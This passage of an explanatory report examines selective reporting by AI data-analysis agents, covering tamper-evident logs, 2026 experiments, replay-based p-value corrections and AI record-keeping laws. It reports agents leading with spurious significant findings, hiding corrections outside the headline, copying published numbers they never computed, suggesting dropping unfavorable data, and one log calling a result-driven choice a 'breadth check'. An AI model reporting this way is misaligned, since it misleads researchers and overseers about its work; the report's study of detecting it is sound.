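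The simplest protection is to send fingerprints to someone both sides trust, such as an auditor or a commercial time-stamping service. For disputes between organizations that have not agreed on a trusted outsider, Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. At the prices they assumed, recording a fingerprint after every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. An agent that made one entry per second would have at most about 100 seconds of work unprotected at any time. Reducing that to ten seconds would cost $22.95 for the same number of entries.

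Fingerprints prove that someone changed a log, but they cannot restore what is missing. The journal that holds the number 404 can tell that the researcher rewrote his log, but it would need a copy of the log to learn that the third analysis found lower wages. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could run a shared ledger for several organizations.

The outsider also has to know which log counts. A researcher could start five logs, deposit fingerprints for all of them and show readers only the best, just as he could register several plans privately and reveal one. One solution is to give each project a single log, opened when the researcher first gets access to the data.

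Rule 17a-4 used to require a broker to give an outside party enough access to hand over the broker's electronic records if regulators asked. Since the 2022 amendments, one of the firm's own senior executives can take on that duty instead.

### Reading time and privacy

Storing a log costs little, but reading it can take a long time. At one minute per entry, a person would need about 40 hours to read the results of Vaccaro's 2,430 versions. Ojewale and colleagues expect that a system in constant use could produce millions of records, so reviewers will need software to summarize them and flag anything unusual.

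Consistent labels make relevant entries easier to find. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a keyword search of an ordinary log for a particular safety check returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the recorder's labeled fields returned only that entry. The researchers planted the incidents and chose the searches, so real investigations will probably be messier.

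Logs can also expose patients' details, trade secrets and employees' working habits. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing descriptions of events instead of full text where possible, and recording who reads the log. The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry's contents with a separate key but leave the time, sequence number and tool name readable. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can then receive only those three keys.

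However, a sender who chooses which entries to unlock can again show only the favorable ones. In the wage study, a reader who receives only the key to the fifth analysis can still see that there were four others. She can ask for their keys and, if the researcher refuses, assume that the results were unfavorable. She could not do this if he had also encrypted the sequence numbers.

Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data. Destroying the encryption keys makes the contents unreadable without breaking the chain, although Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this would satisfy European law in every case. A sender could also destroy the keys to hide an unwelcome result permanently, which is a good reason for someone else to hold a copy.

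## What AI analysts try, what they report, and how the record can correct it

Researchers who study selective reporting by people usually have to guess at the unpublished analyses. When an AI agent runs the analysis, they can log every attempt and compare the log with the final report, as several teams did in 2026.

### One report from 100 analyses

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents four contested questions, each with a fixed dataset. The questions were whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas, short statements of belief such as support for or opposition to immigration, and assigned 20 agents to each persona.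 They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result.

Each agent ran 100 specifications in ten rounds of ten, then picked one to report. A specification is a complete set of choices about variables, sample and statistical model.

On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human research teams that had analyzed the same survey data. Teams that favored immigration tended to find that it raised support for welfare, and teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it lowered support. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration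 figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship from the data.

The logs show that the bias entered in two places, the first of which was exploration. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. In one case, two agents got almost the same small negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and switched to a different kind of model.

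The agents also introduced bias when they chose what to report. On all four questions, the reported result fitted the agent's persona better than the average result from its last round did.

The finished reports gave little sign of this. A different AI model reviewed a summary of each reported analysis and passed 137 of the 160 (86%) as free of major errors. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields checked a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31, though they often disagreed with one another. In each case, reviewers saw only the reported result and could not tell how many others there were.

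A run cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per specification, so finding a false positive in random data would cost about 34 cents on average, not the $34 estimated earlier.

### Asking for one compelling finding

The agents in that experiment had to run 100 specifications, so the experiment cannot show how much an agent would search on its own. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested this with simulated data from a randomized trial of a job-support program. The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months, and the program had no effect on any of them. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study and invited it to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants.

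The four agents, two GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic, led with a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single planned test.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Median number of tests disclosed in those reports | Of those reports, share that corrected for multiple tests | Share that gave the corrected p-value in the opening |
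|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

An ordinary method can produce rates this high. Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 tests, which would produce at least one significant result 60% of the time if the tests were independent. Agents could also test subgroups.

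GPT-6-Luna did much the same with data from three real experiments in which the researchers had replaced the actual treatment with a meaningless one. It reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

The last two columns of the table show where the reports disclosed the search. Three of the four agents almost always applied a correction somewhere in the report, but the headline p-value was never the corrected one. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of these reports opened without giving a concrete reason to doubt the finding. A careful reader of the full text could learn that the result might be due to chance, but someone who read only the first paragraph usually could not.

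### Leading prompts

Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, gave two AI agents four published political science datasets with little or no effect to find. According to the summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described searching for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents searched systematically through specifications. The estimates rose most where the study's design left the most choices open.

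This seems to conflict with the 54% to 98% that Gunsilius and colleagues found under a mild request. The difference may be that their prompt let the agent choose the question as well as the method. An agent that refuses to distort the answer to a fixed question can still choose, from dozens of questions, one with a striking answer.

A leading prompt can also change the conclusion without changing the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the immigration question. They then repeated the runs, telling the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration lowers support for welfare.

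| Agent | Runs that supported the hypothesis, ordinary prompt | Runs that supported it, leading prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Under the leading prompt, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it was somewhat less likely to write down in advance what would count as support. Twelve of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs concluded that there was support. Under the ordinary prompt, nine plans had no rule, and only two of those runs concluded that there was support. A pre-analysis plan therefore needs to specify how the results will determine the conclusion, as well as which analyses to run.

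Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested Claude Code and Codex on a narrower job, reproducing published results from the original data and code. They report that subtle changes in wording could push agents toward searching for specifications that confirmed the published result. The benchmark also contained ten tasks that could not be done because data or code were missing. Both agents recognized all ten when they had only the research files. When the researchers added the published paper, the success rate on these tasks fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the published number. Copying the number goes beyond selective reporting, since the agent presents a result it never produced. It would be visible in a log because no logged step would have generated the number.

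Balani and Panda tested how prompts affect a language model's description of finished results. They gave the model fixed summaries of a study and varied only the instructions. When told to be brutally critical of a study that had found a real effect, the model reached the wrong conclusion in 97% of its answers, compared with none under a neutral prompt. When told to look hard for positive signals in a study too small to be conclusive, it usually declared, wrongly, that there was no effect. Another language model judged the answers, so the exact rates depend on that judge.

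Leading requests also occur in everyday work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff analyze A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Ordinary code computes every figure in the agent's reports, so the model cannot simply make up a number. But in some sessions the agent suggested dropping the days with unfavorable results. Some users asked it to find a seven-day period with a significant effect, or a valid reason for removing a particular date. Meta now audits completed sessions for requests and suggestions like these.

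### Where the findings conflict

The studies differ on whether a stated belief is enough to bias an agent. Miao and colleagues found large gaps between personas. But when Alizadeh and colleagues assigned agents the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimate did not change.

Gunsilius and colleagues reran the persona experiment after rebuilding the data, because the file Miao and colleagues distributed assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, 22 of 37 acceptable reports were significant in the direction of the persona, about the same share as before, while no acceptable reports were with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

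The most likely explanation is that the models changed. The task may also have mattered, because the agents in the persona experiment had to pick one result, while those run by Alizadeh and colleagues reported many. But the newer models' resistance to personas did not stop them from reporting selectively. GPT-6-Luna ignored its persona and still reported a significant effect in 98% of the simulated trials where there was none.

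No model family is consistently more careful than another. Claude Code gave way to the leading prompt and Codex mostly did not, but in an experiment described below, an Anthropic model resisted a request for the most compelling result while OpenAI's models did not. Gunsilius and colleagues cite Queen and Zou (2026), who found that most findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months, so a correction based on a fixed estimate of how much agents cheat would soon be out of date.

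### Comparing a result with other defensible analyses

Miao and colleagues propose using the agents' logs to judge a reported result, whether a person or an agent produced it. Their measure, the m-value (short for multiverse value), is the chance that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. A p-value instead describes what would happen if the data changed and the analysis stayed the same.

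To estimate the m-value, researchers run many agents with opposing and neutral personas and log every specification. Other agents repair errors and reject flawed analyses, and the remaining analyses form the comparison group. The m-value is twice the share of this group with estimates at least as high as the reported one, or at least as low, whichever share is smaller. If 20 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one, and that is the smaller share, the m-value is 2 × 20/1,000 = 0.04. The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction.

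On the immigration question, 60 runs produced 4,392 acceptable specifications for about $100. The middle 95% of their results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, so an author could have defended either conclusion.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams' analyses had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant ones. One anti-immigration team reported a strong negative effect with an m-value of 0.03, meaning only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative.

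The excess of extreme results could come from selective reporting, or from people using methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that did not appear in the agents' logs.

The m-value also depends on which agents make up the comparison group. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding a more extreme persona could make an unusual result look normal without any change in the data or the analysis. A result with a low m-value can still be correct. In the earlier example of a treatment that halved recovery among mild cases, if most analysts left out how severe each patient's illness was, the analyst who included it would get an unusual but correct result.

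### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues correct the reported p-value itself. They ask how much more likely the agent was to report this analysis because it looked significant, and answer by running the agent again on altered data. The method has four steps:

1. The agent analyzes the full dataset, reports a result with p-value *u*, and saves a program that repeats the chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws random subsamples of the data, often a tenth of the original size, and runs the saved program on each. The subsamples fall into a favorable group, with a p-value of *u* or less, and an unfavorable group.
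3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt and no memory of earlier runs, analyze subsamples from both groups from scratch.
4. The researcher counts how often they choose the original analysis in each group.

The selection multiplier is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis when the data favor it, divided by its overall rate of choosing it. The corrected p-value is the original one times the multiplier. This follows in one line from Bayes' rule:

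P(p ≤ *u* | chosen) = P(p ≤ *u*) × P(chosen | p ≤ *u*) / P(chosen) = *u* × multiplier.

The last step holds because, when there is no effect, a valid p-value is at or below *u* with probability *u*. A reader needs the left side, which is the chance of a p-value this small given that the agent chose to report this analysis.

The formula gives the right answer in a case that is easy to check. Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent analyses of random data and always reports the one with the smallest p-value. Any one analysis has a 5% chance of being reported, but that chance rises to about 64% if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The multiplier is therefore 0.64/0.05, or 12.8, and the formula corrects a reported p-value of 0.05 to 0.64. This matches the 64% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.05 or less in 20 tries.

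In a real application, GPT-6-Luna was given the immigration data and asked, as if by a group that favors immigration, for the most compelling finding. It tested six measures of support for welfare and reported the one on help for the unemployed (p = 0.0123) because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Yet the comparison appeared in the log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

The replays indicated otherwise. The agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones (6.4%). If there were no effect, only 1.23% of datasets would be favorable, so its overall rate is

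0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% ≈ 6.5%.

The multiplier is 15.8/6.5, or about 2.42, which raises the p-value from 0.0123 to about 0.030. The result is still significant, but the same multiplier would raise a p-value of 0.03 to about 0.073, which is not significant.

The same analysis had an m-value of 0.23, which is unremarkable. Just under 12% of the analyses that agents tried on these data gave an estimate at least as negative. The two measures are compatible, because an agent can pick a result partly for its significance even if many other analyses would have given something similar.

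Gunsilius and colleagues also tried the method on a classic study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked the agent for the most statistically compelling result it could justify.

| Agent | Original p-value | Same choice on favorable subsamples | Same choice on unfavorable subsamples | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
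|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |

In about 97% of its replays, Sonnet did not lead with the most compelling result, so its p-value needs no correction here. But it led with a significant result in 74% of the simulated trials, so the multiplier has to be measured for each task.

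### Why counting the tests is not enough

A reader with a complete log could use a simpler correction: multiply the p-value by the number of analyses in the log. GPT-6.1-Sol did this to its own result in the minimum-wage study. It counted 26 specifications and raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the p-value from the replays was 0.053.

Correcting for the number of analyses in the log penalizes each one equally, but agents do not choose purely by significance. GPT-6-Luna's replays favored one standard measure of employment, using it 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a stronger result. When the choice depends only partly on the results, multiplying the p-value by the full count can make a real effect appear insignificant. In 49 simulated trials with a moderate real effect, Sol's own handling of multiple tests left 30 results significant, while a correction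 based on how the agent chose left 39.

The count can also be too small. The number of tests an agent runs depends on what it finds along the way, and Sol reported running between 6 and 194 across the replays. The false-positive rate depends on both the analyses the agent ran on the actual data and those it would have run if the early results had been different, but a log can list only the analyses it ran.

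### How well replay works

The replay correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials with no effect, and from 97% to 5.9% in the real data with a meaningless treatment.

The correction also misses some real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues added an effect that a single planned test would detect 79% of the time, the replay test detected it 49.5% of the time. With a larger effect, the detection rates were 99% and 88%. A researcher who knows the question in advance is therefore better off planning one test. Replay is meant for cases where the agent has already explored the data.

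It also depends on several conditions, most importantly that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data. Suppose a researcher reads an agent's first report, notices that a program seems to help women, and starts a new run that tells the agent to test the program's effect on women's employment. Every replay of the new prompt will choose that analysis, so the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same, even though the researcher picked the question after seeing the result. The method does not account for a person's choices between runs, including which run to keep. A log that includes the first run would reveal the change of prompt, but not how large a correction to make.

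The method also requires the agent to choose the same way on a small subsample as on the full dataset. If a faint pattern influences its choice among 2,000 people but disappears among 200, the replays will miss part of the selection, and running more replays will not help. The method also fails if the agent rarely makes the same choice twice. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, no replay chose the original analysis, so the researchers could not estimate a corrected p-value and treated the result as not significant.

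The replays also need the same model with the same settings, which is a problem if the provider has withdrawn the model. Cost is another limit, since 1,000 replays to check one result would cost $1,680 at $1.68 a run.

### Why nobody can replay a person

Replay works because an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. Human analysts who have seen that the third outcome is significant cannot forget it, so their choices on a subsample would reflect what they knew about the full data. They also could not repeat the analysis 1,000 times, and they would know that someone was checking whether they favored good results. Gunsilius and colleagues hid the check from the agents by giving each one its own copy of the files. They also changed the sample sizes in the documentation, because agents in early trials had noticed that these did not match the data.

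Replay shows afterward what an AI analyst would have reported if the data had come out differently, without any commitment in advance. The older institutions have no equivalent, since registries and audit trails record only what a sender did. A pre-analysis plan addresses this gap by making the sender choose before he sees the data, and Thomas and colleagues' method of registering a prompt for the next AI model does the same for an agent.

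The closest equivalent with human analysts is to give many teams the same dataset, as in the immigration study. This shows how much analysts differ, but not how strongly any one of them favored a significant result. It also requires dozens of teams for a single question, and the teams know they are being studied.

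## Rules for recording and disclosing AI investigations

Miao and colleagues could compare each agent's report with the 99 analyses it left out because they ran the experiment and kept the logs. Other readers can do this only if someone is required to keep a record and show it to them. Readers of an AI developer's report on its own model have the same problem. The developer may have run hundreds of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and described only a few. Several laws now require AI companies to keep or disclose records, but they differ in whether a developer must list every evaluation or may summarize the ones it selects.

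### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use, but for most systems the Act does not list them.

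It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from camera footage against a database. The log must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. It does not have to include inputs that matched nobody. If police search for a suspect with eight photographs and only the eighth, a blurry one, produces a match, a log that meets the minimum could include that photograph and omit the seven clearer ones.

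Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can read the provider's logs on request but must keep them confidential, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act. Six months is a short time, since American brokers keep trading records for six years. A rejected loan applicant who complained after a year might find that the log no longer existed.

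These logs record what a system does once it is in use. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a separate technical file on the developer's own tests, including "test logs and all test reports", dated and signed. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a list of every evaluation. The provider must keep the file available to authorities for ten years but does not have to publish it. The requirement covers the "validation and testing procedures used", so a provider might argue that it excludes a test it abandoned on an earlier version.

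Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex generally exempts systems on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly. It also lets the European Commission relax providers' logging duties for products whose own safety rules protect people equally well.

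Even then, the rules will not cover most of the analysis discussed so far. An agent that helps a social scientist analyze a survey would not usually count as high-risk.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, must document their evaluation strategies and results if the models pose a "systemic risk", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A systemic risk is a large-scale danger, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign, explains what this documentation involves.

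Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and explain how the company ran and scored each test and how scores compare across versions of the model. The company makes the first judgment about which results are relevant.

The code also guards against hand-picked examples by requiring at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But if a model behaved dangerously in 10% of its test runs, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples showed it. The company must also send any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples.

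The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets a summary without sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator therefore sees a much fuller record than a customer choosing between two models, who sees what each company selected.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports that summarize their risk assessments and any outside evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. If an assessment rested on 50 evaluations, its summary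 could mention only three of them.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Assembly lists changes that made the internal assessments confidential, excused misleading statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither the frameworks nor the incident reports would show how many evaluations a developer had run.

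Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor could compare a developer's published results with its internal records. But if she sees only the evaluations the developer gives her, she is in the same position as the reviewer who received one good battery test out of four.

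| Rule | Applies from | Does it require a list of every evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs of use | December 2027 or August 2028 | No, it covers events while the system is in use |
| EU AI Act, technical file | December 2027 or August 2028 | Nearly: all test reports, for authorities only |
| EU code for general-purpose models | When a company signs | Nearly: all results relevant to systemic risk, for the AI Office only |
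| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No, it requires summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not through its frameworks or incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2027, with audits from 2028 | Only if auditors demand one |

### Designing a duty to log

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. The document states scientific opinion and is not binding. To turn the principle into a legal duty to log what AI systems investigate, a legislator would have to settle four points.

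**What counts as one investigation.** An agent in the persona experiment ran 100 specifications and reported one. If the law counted each run of an agent as one investigation, the log would look complete with one investigation and one result. A safer rule would log every command that returns a result and let readers group the entries. A company that publishes a result should also have to disclose every analysis bearing on it, whichever prompt, dataset or version of the model produced it. A rule limited to released models would leave out the 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena. The EU code generally counts the most advanced versions of a model together, including those without safeguards.

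The log should also include the instructions people give the AI. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who delegated what and who was supposed to check it. For selective reporting, the most important entry may be a manager's request to find a week with a significant result.

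The AI Act leaves logs with the companies that have the most reason to edit them. Depositing cryptographic fingerprints of the logs with an outside party would expose later changes.

Regulators can read most of these records, but they are seldom the people a selective report is meant to persuade. A law could make the list of evaluations public and reserve their contents for regulators and auditors. Customers could then see that a company had run 12 tests and reported three, and ask about the other nine.

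Under the amended AI Act, if the AI Office formally orders a company that builds systems on its own general-purpose models to provide information, it can fine the company for an incomplete answer as well as a false one. It can also add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

The size of the penalty matters as much as its scope. Suppose a developer gains $10 million by hiding a bad evaluation and would lose that money if caught. By the formula from Dahm and colleagues, a $1 million fine, the maximum in California, would deter it only if the state caught at least 91% of such cases. A rule that is cheaper to enforce would follow Kasy and Spiess in counting as failed any evaluation that a company started but did not report. The company would then lose by leaving a result out, even if the regulator never imposed a fine.

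### The penalty for honesty

A researcher who admits to trying many analyses may look worse than one who says nothing. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives a way to calculate the difference. It measures a result by how much more likely the result is to look convincing if the claim is true than if it is false. In the paper's running example, a true claim produces a convincing result 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, so a convincing result multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 45.

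Now suppose the researcher made 20 independent attempts and reported the best. A false claim would produce at least one convincing result with probability 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A convincing result therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.90/0.33, or about 2.7. If the claim was initially as likely to be true as false, a reader who knows about the 20 attempts should be 73% confident in it, while a reader who assumes there was only one attempt will be 98% confident.

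The penalty depends on what readers assume when a researcher discloses no log. If a journal treated every result without a log as the best of 100 attempts, the same result would multiply the odds by only 1.04, and the researcher who admitted to 20 would come out ahead. This is unraveling again, and it works only if readers are more suspicious than most participants in the disclosure experiments were. A compulsory log works without that suspicion. The rule would disadvantage someone who ran one analysis and kept no record, but keeping a log takes so little effort that few people would have a good excuse.

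Honest researchers also need protection from readers who count overlapping analyses as if they were independent attempts. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring the false-positive rate by running the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing what to report, on data in which the effect is absent. Gunsilius and colleagues did this when they replaced real treatments with meaningless ones. Publishing this rate would help readers judge the result better than the number of attempts alone would.

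### Trade secrets and privacy

Logs can reveal a company's failed designs, its prompts and its customers' conversations. Existing rules mostly protect this information by limiting who can read the records. California exempts reports of safety incidents from its public records law, for example, and the EU code lets companies remove commercial secrets from the summaries they publish.

Publishing only the number and subject of evaluations would reveal much less, but it could still help competitors. For instance, a sudden run of tests on biological weapons might suggest that an unreleased model had become unusually good at biology. Publishing the list only when the model is released would reduce this problem, and an auditor could confirm the list was complete without publishing anything else.

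Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping logs of use than to keeping logs of evaluations. A hiring system's log describes real applicants, whereas a developer can often test a model on invented cases. The AI Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for logs of use. Developers could keep evaluation records for much longer without conflicting with that law if the records contain no personal data.

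### Whether a watched AI looks less

In Herresthal's example, a drug company stopped testing early when the regulator could see its work. An AI developer also has a commercial interest in its test results, even if the agent running the tests does not. A developer that expects embarrassing results can tell its agent to run five tests instead of 500, and the log will accurately record five. Requiring a minimum set of tests would limit this, though the developer could still choose not to run any others.

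The agent might also search less on its own if it knew that an auditor would read every step. The theory can't be used to predict whether it would, because it assumes a sender who weighs the downside of a test against the gain from persuading someone, and an agent may not behave that way. Researchers could test this by giving many copies of an agent the same data and telling only half of them that an auditor will read the log. If the informed copies ran fewer analyses or found fewer problems, logging would have the same drawback for AI as observation has in Herresthal's model.

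The agents would have to be unaware of the comparison. Bengio and colleagues list "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, among the tendencies that make safety testing harder.
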